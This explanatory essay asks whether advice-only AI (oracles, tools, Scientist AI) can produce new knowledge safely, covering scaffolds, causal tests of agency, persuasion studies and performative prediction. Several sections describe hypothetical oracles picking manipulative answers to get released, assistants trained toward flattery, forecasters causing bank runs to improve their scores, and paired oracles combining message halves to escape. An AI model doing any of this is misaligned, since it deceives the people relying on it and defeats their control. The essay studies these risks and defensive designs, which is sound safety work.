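# Can an AI that produces new knowledge only advise, and leave all action to people?

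## Oracles, tools and agents: the terms and their history

An advisory system is an AI that only gives answers, predictions or plans, which people may or may not act on. It does not run experiments, send messages or buy anything. Researchers who fear that people could lose control of very capable AI have discussed such systems since at least 2008, mostly because they seem to leave every decision with a person. The best-known current version is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for an AI that explains data and estimates probabilities while scientists do everything else. Researchers don't yet know whether such a system could produce new knowledge as well as an AI that runs its own research, and people disagree about whether limiting it to advice would make it safe.

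"New knowledge" can mean several things. An explanation, such as a proposed cause for a disease, is a theory that accounts for data people already have. A proof establishes a mathematical statement, and anyone with the training or the right software can check it at a desk. An experimental finding depends on a measurement that a person or machine has to make, so an AI without a laboratory can at most predict the result beforehand or interpret it afterwards. A research plan is knowledge about how to get more knowledge, since it lays out which experiments to do and in what order.

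### The types of system

An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. Writers usually imagine it as very capable and cut off from other ways of affecting the world, though a pocket calculator is also an oracle for arithmetic. A *tool* works out options and shows them to a user, but doesn't carry them out. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions to achieve a goal, adjusting to what happens. A navigation app is a tool and a self-driving car is an agent, even if both compute the same route.

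*Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, traces this sense of "oracle" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the early debate took place on the LessWrong forum. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom sorted advanced AI into four "castes": oracles, tools, genies and sovereigns. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised the scheme in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. Both are agents, and the difference between them is slight. By Grace's reading, an AI that held an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign.

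Bostrom's oracle may be a tool with nothing agent-like about it, or a rational agent whose only permitted act is to answer questions. The two could look identical from the outside. Bostrom also thought that each caste of AI could more or less emulate the others, so the choice between them is about how to keep control and has little to do with what the AI could ultimately achieve.

Grace preferred to place the types on two scales, goal-directedness and oversight. Goal-directedness is the extent to which an AI acts on a set of preferences, rather than reacting to stimuli or following rules regardless of the consequences. Oversight is the degree to which people have a continuing say in what it does. People usually think of a tool as low on the first scale and high on the second, because someone is using it and making decisions all the time. But an AI can be low on both. Grace imagined one that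 continually reads scientific papers and writes accurate, engaging science books, without anyone directing it and without working towards any particular outcome. By her definitions, it would still be a tool, despite having very little oversight.

### Karnofsky's two steps

The idea of a tool as a distinct design for general AI owes most to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2011 he was evaluating the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on how to give a future superhuman AI goals acceptable to people. On 10 May he spoke by telephone with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought the institute's work important, and suggested that a computer able to calculate the consequences of different actions could simply report them. They continued the discussion by email into June, and Karnofsky wrote out his design as a short program (Karnofsky and Tallinn,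 2011).

The program first turns the user's request into a scoring rule. For each action on a fixed list, it then predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome, and keeps the action if the score beats the best so far. It reports the best-scoring action through an interface that breaks the action into parts and shows the predicted results at different times and under different assumptions. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to be better than what people or computers could already do.

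A year later he reduced this to two steps in a long critique of the institute. A forum member reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Tools and agents share the first step, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. Put together with the 2011 program, this comes to

A* = the action A with the highest P(f(A, D)),

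where f(A, D) is the outcome that the program predicts for action A from the data D, and P scores that outcome. In the second step a tool displays A*, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that also score well. An agent executes A*. A programmer who can isolate the first step can attach either ending to it, and Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software allowed this.

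His example was Google Maps, meaning the whole software package, including the display. As he understood it, Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings to get another, and can also print the route, email it or ignore it. A person still has to drive the car. Some programs can either act or only advise. IBM's Watson chose and spoke its answers when it played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its top candidates with their scores and let a person give the answer.

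Research consists largely of enlarging the data set D, which Karnofsky's tool takes as given. If more data would help, the tool displays what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it. Karnofsky did allow for a small, predetermined set of safe actions, such as querying a Google service. He also allowed for giving the tool more freedom to gather data once experience had shown that particular steps of human review were unnecessary.

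By 2012, Karnofsky also distinguished a tool from an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was either an AI with its own goals that people hoped to keep confined, or one whose designers had made it "wish" to answer helpfully. His tool had no driving goal of either kind. But in emails from 2011, he had described the same design as a form of oracle. The terms have never been used consistently, so it is safer to judge a proposal by what the system outputs and how it produces those outputs than by its label.

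### From 2008 to 2026

People had suggested question-answering AI before Karnofsky introduced the term "tool AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's leading theorist, had already rejected the idea that an AI needs no goals if it only answers questions, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Karnofsky knew the post and thought it missed his point. Yudkowsky replied to him at length in 2012, arguing among other things that an AI that only shows people plans has hidden dangers of its own.

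The same year, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published "Thinking Inside the Box", the main academic treatment of oracles. They proposed a conceptual architecture for an oracle and reviewed ways to control it, from physical security (the "boxing" of the title) to deciding which questions are safe to ask. Two years later, *Superintelligence* brought the ideas of the oracle and the tool to a much wider readership.

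Bengio revived the idea in February 2025. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that people should by default picture general AI as a tool, because practically all software worked that way. By 2025, however, the leading companies were building general-purpose agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, a predictor without goals. They acknowledged its likeness to the oracles of Armstrong and his co-authors.

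Bengio explained the change of direction more personally in *Introducing LawZero*. AI research, especially his own, had long taken human intelligence as its model, including its capacity for agency, and he now doubted that this was wise as machines approached or passed human competence. He launched the non-profit LawZero to build the alternative, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. On 2 July 2026, LawZero announced a mathematical safety case for the design in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The proposal, once only a suggestion on a forum, is now a research programme with a staff and a body of theory.

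### Model and scaffold

Karnofsky pictured programmers working out the prediction function and writing it themselves. In current AI, training produces this function, which requires separating two things that he could treat as one program.

A *model* is a large mathematical function. Training adjusts its internal numbers so that it fits data or scores well on tasks. The trained model takes an input, such as a passage of text, and returns an output, such as probabilities for the next word. A *predictor* is a model that outputs the probability that a statement is true, such as a 0.3 probability that a compound is toxic to the liver. A *scaffold* is ordinary program code that calls a model repeatedly, connects it to other software or to machines, and determines what happens to its outputs. The system also includes the people who type in the questions and read the replies.

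Tallinn described a scaffold in 2011 without using the word. He imagined a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks an oracle for the best packets of data to send to the internet in order to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle only answers questions, but the combination is a lethal agent. Bengio and colleagues describe a modern counterpart. Someone could write code that repeatedly asks their Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out each reply, and feeds the resulting observations back in as the next input.

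The terms "oracle", "tool" and "agent" are therefore best kept for whole systems, since the same model can be part of any of them. When a company or laboratory describes its AI as an assistant that only makes suggestions, the description may fit the model but not the system in which it runs.

### Intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness

The older definitions sort systems into categories. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on earlier frameworks by David Krueger and Max Tegmark, instead use three properties that a system can have to varying degrees. Their concern is the loss of human control, and they hold that an AI must have all three properties to pose that danger. A later overview from LawZero presents the same account for non-specialists.

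*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, which includes reasoning from it.

*Affordances* are the ways a system can change the world, such as running code, sending messages or moving a robot arm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot act on the world. An AI on an isolated computer can do slightly more, because it interacts with its operators. An internet connection adds far more affordances, though it may look like a narrow channel. Human hackers have done a lot through one, and the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely.

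*Goal-directedness*, the hardest of the three terms to define, is a system's tendency to favour some outcomes over others and to choose its outputs accordingly. Bengio and colleagues describe it in terms of symmetry. On their account, a goal-directed system prefers one state of its environment to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, but an image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not qualify. The classifier would acquire a preference if its developers counted one category twice as heavily as another.

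Language models can become goal-directed during training or use. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model that has only learned the statistical distribution of human text is not goal-directed. Developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards by training it to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters like. Even without that training, a scaffold can write a goal into the input text, and the model will then produce what a person with that goal would probably have written.

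An oracle has few affordances by definition, but it may or may not be goal-directed, so Bostrom could allow for two kinds. Scientist AI is meant to have no goal-directedness and very few affordances. Its designers think that removing one of the three properties would prevent most of the risk, but they restrict two because agency comes in degrees and they want a safety margin.

### One request in three designs

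A search for a drug illustrates the definitions in practice. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, describes an AI trained on a large set of chemical structures, each labeled by whether it turned out to be a useful drug in people. The AI then classifies new structures. Suppose a hospital's researchers have such a model and a library of a million untested compounds, and want to find a drug for a kidney disease that has no treatment.

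| Step | Oracle | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing compounds to test | Researchers choose, after asking about particular compounds | The AI ranks the library; researchers choose from the ranking | The AI ranks the library and chooses |
| Carrying out the tests | Laboratory staff | Laboratory staff | Laboratory machines, on the AI's instructions |
| Seeing the results first | Researchers | Researchers | The AI |
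| Choosing the next test | Researchers, who may ask further questions | Researchers, who may request a new ranking | The AI |
| Deciding on trials in patients | Doctors | Doctors | Doctors, if the scaffold stops there |

With an oracle, the researchers have to know what to ask. They might ask how likely it is that a certain compound reduces scarring in kidney tissue, and get a probability of 0.07. They might then ask about its chemical relatives, or why the first scored so low. Even if every answer is excellent, the search can fail because nobody asked about the right family of compounds. Test results reach the model only if someone includes them in a later question.

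With a tool, the researchers state the aim and the machine searches the library. Here P might be the probability that a compound slows the disease without damaging the liver, and D the labelled structures. The tool scores all million compounds and displays the best twenty, with the predicted effects and side effects of each. If the researchers add that patients must be able to swallow the drug as a pill, the ranking changes. If the model was trained on few compounds like the leading candidates, the tool can suggest measuring a specific property first. Someone still has to decide whether the measurement is worth the money and, if so, make it.

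The agent may use the same model, library and P. Its scaffold sends the top twenty to a robotic laboratory, reads the measurements, adds them to D and scores the library again. The researchers set the aim at the start and may hear nothing until there is a candidate worth a clinical trial. In Bostrom's terms, the system is a genie if it then stops and waits for another command. It is a sovereign if its mandate is to reduce deaths from kidney disease by whatever research looks most promising, and it moves on to the next project unprompted.

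The hospital could also have its agent pause before every order until a researcher signs it. Bostrom considered a similar arrangement, a genie or sovereign with a preview function that describes what it is about to do. In principle, the signature turns the agent back into a tool. In practice, how far it does so depends on whether the researcher reads the order, understands it, and sometimes refuses.

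## When giving advice counts as acting

An AI that ranks compounds for the kidney researchers affects the world through them. Its ranking is useful only if someone tests it. If the researchers do, the ranking determines which chemicals their laboratory buys and perhaps, years later, which drugs patients take. Some critics conclude that no AI can be useful without acting on the world.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assumed that an oracle is perfectly confined, so that it can affect the world only through its answers, and pointed out that the danger then lies in those answers. In their model, people ask the oracle a question and it picks one of many possible outputs. At least one of these, *e*, would eventually lead people to release the oracle, which would give it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward therefore outputs *e*. Bengio, in *FAQ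 on Catastrophic AI Risks*, warns that an AI could be catastrophically dangerous even if it needed people for every physical act, so long as it could manipulate or pay them.

The usual reply is that having effects is different from choosing outputs for their effects. Every answer that someone reads has effects, but Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is dangerous because it picks *e* for its effects. However, a truthful answer and a manipulative one can consist of the same words, so defending this reply requires a way to tell them apart other than by reading the output.

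### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its outputs affected the world differently. A policy is the rule that determines a system's outputs from its observations. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would have been the same size in a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is one, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

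Their simplest worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

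against 0.30 if it chooses left. Lower *q* to 0.1 and the two figures swap, so a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. It also goes left if *q* stays at 0.9 but the ice gets so bad that *p* drops to 0.25, because setting off to the left is then the best way to end up on the right.

The test has two conditions. First, the system must have a chance to learn of the change before its policy is fixed, because a change it learns of later can't show whether it would adapt. Second, the adaptation must disappear when the system's output no longer affects anything. If the mouse's choice had no influence on where it ended up, the position of the cheese would give it no reason to choose differently. A system that still responds to changes in the world when its output has no effect is only tracking the world.

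Many systems adapt only while people are making them. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat keeps switching at the same temperatures, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most AI trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), because it adapts during training and its policy is then frozen. Judging a trained adviser therefore requires knowing what its training rewarded.

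So asking whether a system is an agent is of little use without also asking what it selects for. Training pushes a predictor towards accuracy, and a different scoring rule would have produced a different predictor. Strictly, the predictor and its training together are an agent whose objective is a good score. This is harmless as long as accuracy is the only way to score well, but when a prediction can make itself true, the system can also score well by changing the outcome.

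### From thermometers to generals

A thermometer is clearly not an agent, because its readings don't depend on how people respond to them. People put on coats when they see that it's freezing, but if they all started undressing instead, the thermometer would still give the same reading.

A weather forecast is sophisticated, and airlines and farmers act on it every day, but it depends on how storms behave and would be the same if nobody read it. In an interview with Bengio, Wiblin compared Scientist AI to a weather model, which predicts the weather without preferring any particular kind. But if a forecaster exaggerates a hurricane to get more people to evacuate, the forecast depends on how many people would leave at each level of alarm, even if it matches the honest forecast on most days.

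A general who only gives orders is plainly an agent. If one regiment always arrives late, the general orders it to set out earlier so that it arrives on time. The fact that a system works only through words is therefore no evidence that it isn't choosing them for their effects.

The chess engine is a harder case. Suppose a person always plays the move the engine ranks first. Together they play as well as if the engine moved the pieces itself. Then the person secretly switches to playing the engine's second choice. A system that chose what to display in order to win this game would start listing the best move second once it learned of the switch. An ordinary engine would still list it first, because it works out what each move would achieve if played and doesn't consider what effect displaying it will have. Karnofsky's tool works in the same way.

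In a forum discussion of Bengio's 2025 paper, the user Raymond D objected that this kind of distinction is thin, because an AI trained only to classify chess moves by quality would differ from a chess-playing agent only in how its outputs are labelled. The objection is right about the model. A player who always follows the classifier will win games, and will also play the wrong moves if its measure of quality is wrong. But the classifier won't try to get around a player who stops following it, and getting around people in this way is what makes a powerful agent hard to control.

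### Route advice and traffic

Navigation apps have large effects on the world through advice alone. Gwern argues that when many drivers follow Google Maps or Waze, they act as extensions of the software and can make an area's traffic much worse. People regularly blame the apps for this, especially in Los Angeles. One mechanism is Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down because each driver takes the route that is fastest for them.

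Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by one of two routes. Each route has one narrow road, which takes *N*/100 minutes when *N* cars use it, and one wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. The city then opens a short link that lets drivers go from the first narrow road to the other in practically no time. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, which is less than the wide road's 45, so everyone uses both narrow roads and needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who switched back to either original route alone would need 85.

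An app that shows each driver the fastest route in current traffic will send all 4,000 into this jam. By the causal test, the app isn't selecting for the jam, because its rule for turning traffic data into routes would stay the same even if half the drivers stopped following its advice. The data would change, and so would the routes it shows.

A second app might predict how drivers respond to its advice and divide them between the two original routes, bringing the journey back to 65 minutes. If it learned that drivers in one district ignore every second instruction, it would change the instructions it sends them. This app does select its advice for the effects on traffic, and drivers are better off with it. So an adviser can do considerable damage without selecting for its effects, and showing that a system doesn't select for them is only part of showing that it's safe.

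### The strong claim

A stronger version of the objection, also raised in the discussion of Bengio's paper, is that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system unless people ignore it completely. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of both Bengio's paper and *Discovering Agents*, called this clearly untrue. He argued that powerful agents are worrying because they select outputs to cause certain outcomes even when people try to prevent them, so their outputs have to depend on what people will do in response. An oracle built to specification chooses its answers by something like truth, which doesn't depend on how people will respond. If people respond differently, the outcome changes and the oracle does nothing to compensate. MacDermott set aside self-fulfilling predictions.

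Applied to the adviser alone, the strong claim fails, as the thermometer already shows. It does better when applied to the adviser and its followers together. Kenton and colleagues analyse a standard design in reinforcement learning that has exactly these two parts. A *critic* estimates the reward that each possible action would bring, and an *actor* takes the action with the highest estimate. If *Y* is the critic's estimate for the chosen action and *R* is the reward that follows, the critic's objective is

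*W* = −(*R* − *Y*)²,

so it does best by being accurate. The actor's objective is simply *Y*, which means following the advice. Neither has an objective that directly rewards changing the world, yet together they steer it towards high reward. A modeller who forgets to treat the actor as an agent will conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world, which is false. A modeller who draws both parts as one box will see the influence at once.

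Kenton and colleagues accept that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. Much of the forum dispute arises because the two sides include different ones. A person who follows every recommendation serves as the actor in the system. Raymond D thought people could easily build an agent by accident once any consistent causal path leads from an oracle's answers to the world, even without feedback. MacDermott agreed that a scaffold with a feedback loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but worried much less about an oracle that writes plans for people. The degree to which an adviser and its users together form an agent depends mostly on how predictably the users follow its advice.

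Whether giving advice counts as acting also depends on how the AI was trained. mattmacdermott proposed that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes, the longer developers measure those outcomes, and the more of the world lies between the model and those outcomes. At one end of this spectrum would be a system trained on a company's share price over several years. At the other end, developers grade the output itself and ignore its effects. He placed the reinforcement learning of current language models in between.

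Chat assistants are a concrete case, because their developers reward them for an effect on the reader, namely approval. When the pleasing answer differs from the true one, this training favours flattery, even if the model can only write text. Removing such a reward can be harder than it looks. Tom Everitt and others proposed that content recommenders should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that they would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. *Discovering Agents*, a later paper he co-wrote, points out a gap in this remedy. If developers fit the user model to past clicks, its predictions will reflect how people's opinions shift after seeing the content. Had people reacted differently, the predictions and the recommendations would also differ, so the system still selects for its influence on opinion.

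### How much words can change

Conversation with a chatbot can shift opinions noticeably. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The leading models of the time moved opinion by about 9 to 12 points. When the researchers followed up on one of these models a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

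One part of the study is close to a laboratory version of selecting for effects. The researchers trained a second model to predict how far each possible reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised persuasion by 2.32 points for open-source models, but only by about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Selecting an adviser for its influence on readers may therefore make its advice less accurate.

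It is less settled whether chatbots persuade better than people. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested 5,267 people on three policies and found no consistent evidence that a chatbot was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) measured an average effect of 0.203 scale points for four chatbots and 0.135 for human persuasion in a trial on immigration that began in August 2025.

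Chatbots can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models urge British adults to sign real petitions, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a roughly seven-minute conversation raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points over a neutral chat. Packing the conversation with information was the most effective way to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Opinion surveys may therefore be a poor guide to what an adviser can get people to do.

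All these participants were in paid studies where they talked with a persuasive chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever there was an opening in the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

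This was partly because openings were rare, and 40% of the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned. But even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The stealth group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Conversations with a research adviser would probably be closer to the open conversation, since scientists would ask about the questions they meant to act on and read the answers closely. They would also be better able than most survey participants to check those answers.

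These experiments don't show that models try to change minds on their own initiative, because the researchers gave them that aim. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models steered to argue a side with models that simply discussed the topic. The models steered to argue produced a large shift. Ordinary discussion had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Even so, a model could try to influence people and fail, or try only on subjects that nobody tested.

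Evidence of intent would have to come from changing how people respond to the advice and checking whether the advice changes too. Suppose the kidney researchers start halving every probability their adviser gives them, and either tell the adviser or retrain it on the results. An adviser that chooses its answers for accuracy would still give a compound a 0.07 probability of working. If that figure rose to 0.14 with no new evidence about the compound, the adviser would be choosing its answers for their effect on what the researchers do next.

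## Answers that change the facts they predict

An adviser rewarded only for accuracy can still gain from influencing its readers. When its forecasts affect the outcome, it can raise its score by making that outcome easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's simplest example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a traffic warning sends drivers down other roads.

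The problem is older than machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to prove that a forecast can influence events and still be correct. Their proofs didn't show how to find such a forecast. Another difficulty is that more than one may exist.

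### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a widely trusted AI publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which so many customers withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them. If the forecast is 0.5 or lower, or if the AI publishes nothing, customers stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.1. If the forecast is above 0.5, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.99.

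Two forecasts, 0.1 and 0.99, are correct here because each matches the probability that results from publishing it. Mathematicians call such a forecast a *fixed point*. A forecast of 0.3 isn't a fixed point, because publishing it makes the probability of a run 0.1.

A common way to score a forecast *p* is by its squared error, (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the actual probability is *q*, the expected squared error is

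(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the actual probability. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, even for a perfect forecaster. If the forecast can't affect *q*, the second term is constant, and the forecaster does best by reporting *q*. A rule that rewards honesty like this is called a *proper scoring rule*.

For the bank, *q* depends on the forecast. Both correct forecasts make the first term zero, which leaves an expected error of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the high one. Announcing a run therefore cuts the expected error to about a ninth, even though nobody gave the AI a preference for bank runs. The AI's track record would also look excellent, because 99 out of 100 announced runs would happen.

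In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never correct. The bank above is an exception because its customers ignore small changes in the forecast. Suppose another bank's customers respond gradually, so that a forecast of *p* leads to a run with probability 0.225 + 0.25*p*. The only correct forecast is 0.3, with an expected squared error of 0.21. But a forecast of 0.2 calms customers enough to lower the probability to 0.275, and its expected error is only 0.205. Understating the risk adds a little to the expected error, but making a run less likely reduces it by more. When Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, with randomly generated responses, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from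 the actual probabilities.

### How training could reward influence

A model that learns only from past bank runs can't change them, so during training it does best by predicting honestly. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways in which a model might still come to exploit its influence. It might search through possible forecasts and output the one with the highest expected score, because its developers built it to do so or because it learned to. A model trained on historical data might also generalise badly and start choosing forecasts for their effects once they can have any.

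Selection after release could have the same result without any search inside the model. Developers might keep the version with the best record, and customers choose forecasting companies in much the same way. If one company's announcements cause the runs they predict, that company will look more accurate than its rivals and win customers. In Hudson's worst case, a very powerful system pushes the whole world towards predictability. Dead people are easier to predict than living ones, so this could threaten human survival.

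### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs meant to be safe even for an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that would get its highest reward by escaping. One of them, the *counterfactual oracle*, gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

1. People ask about a quantity *F* that they will be able to measure later. For the bank, *F* is 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't.
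2. The oracle gives an answer *o*, and a random process decides whether to erase it. The probability of erasure is small.
3. If the process doesn't erase the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read *o*.
4. If the process does erase it, nobody ever reads *o*. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the actual value of *F*, and scores the answer.

The reward is

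*R* = *I*_E × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if erasure happened and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper scoring rule such as −(*F* − *o*)².

The oracle can be rewarded only when the bank's customers have seen no forecast, so the probability of a run is then 0.1 whatever the oracle wrote. An answer of 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.09, while an answer of 0.99 has an expected squared error of 0.89² + 0.09, or about 0.88, so announcing the run is now a bad choice. When people do read the forecast, they see 0.1, which is still correct because a low forecast keeps customers calm. The design also removes the reward for manipulation, provided that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring, because the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads a manipulative answer.

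The drawback is that the answers describe a world in which nobody read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would have been correct only at 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts, but not for published ones.

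### The low-bandwidth oracle

People always read the answer of a *low-bandwidth oracle*, but it can only choose from a list that they have already judged safe. The extreme version can answer only yes or no, and it is hard to see how either answer could persuade anyone to release the oracle. People act on the answer, see what happens, and then set the oracle's reward. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the oracle is asked which company on a stock exchange will have the best-performing shares over the next week. The reward runs from 1 for naming the best performer to 0 for naming the worst.

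Each reward has to depend on a single answer. Otherwise the oracle might give a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people trust only messages of up to 5 bits but need a 10-bit answer, which picks one of 1,024 possibilities. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Unless they can check the first half before asking for the second, the two halves could combine into a message that gets both oracles released.

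Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers limits how much it can communicate, but doesn't prevent the bank run, because one word can be enough to start a panic. If the oracle is asked whether there will be a run, "yes" would be right with probability 0.99 and "no" with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is higher if it answers "yes" and causes the run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

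### Which research questions fit

A counterfactual oracle is suited to predicting measurements that will take place whether or not anyone reads the prediction. The kidney researchers could ask it what a test already scheduled for next week will show. But if they test a compound only after a favourable answer, the automatic system has nothing to score when the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise argue that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is erased. The laboratory therefore has to run some tests without seeing the advice.

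Answers can be long if a machine can score them. For example, an oracle could write a mathematical proof of several hundred pages, and proof-checking software could grade it on the occasions when nobody reads it.

A low-bandwidth oracle is better suited to choosing among options that people already have. The researchers could give it a list of twenty compounds and ask which to test first. Armstrong and O'Rourke also discuss asking which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. Since one project's success is hard to judge on its own, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. People could judge the difference from their overall impression of the two projects.

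A long and original research plan fits neither design well. Scoring an erased plan by its results would require a machine to carry it out, perhaps for years, without any person having read it. That would give the oracle the kind of power over the world that its designers wanted to withhold. Scoring the plan on how promising it looks would avoid this, but would reward the oracle for making plans look promising, whether or not they would work.

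A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a list that people set in advance, and they can't list a plan that nobody has thought of yet. They could allow every text of up to ten pages, but some of those texts would be manipulative. The oracle could instead build the plan through a series of small choices, but this would work only if people could check each choice before the next. A choice made in the first month of a project may not prove right or wrong until the fifth year.

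### Changing the scoring rule

Later researchers have looked for scoring rules that reward honesty even when people read every forecast. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a correct one, given a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules make accuracy matter exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with one might be less accurate near 1/2 than near 2/3. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can achieve the same precision. If several forecasts are correct, the rules for yes-or-no questions still favour either the highest or the lowest.

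Another approach is to score each forecast against the probabilities that followed the previous forecast, rather than those it brings about itself. The forecaster finds the best forecast for those probabilities, publishes it and repeats. If it starts by putting the chance of a run on the bank at 0.3, it observes runs with probability 0.1, moves to 0.1 and stays there. If it starts at 0.7, it moves to 0.99 and stays there. The result depends on the starting point, not on which outcome is more predictable, though the process can still end in a run by accident. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this kind of retraining converges when the world responds mildly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error is sufficiently well behaved.

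Sometimes no single forecast is correct. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 0.5, the government orders social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise it does nothing and there are many. Perdomo showed that an algorithm that may randomise can always find forecasts that match events on average, however the public responds, but that these forecasts can be useless. A forecaster could toss a coin each time to choose between 0.50 and 0.51. Case numbers would be high after about half of the forecasts, so the average would be about right, but nobody would learn anything from an individual forecast.

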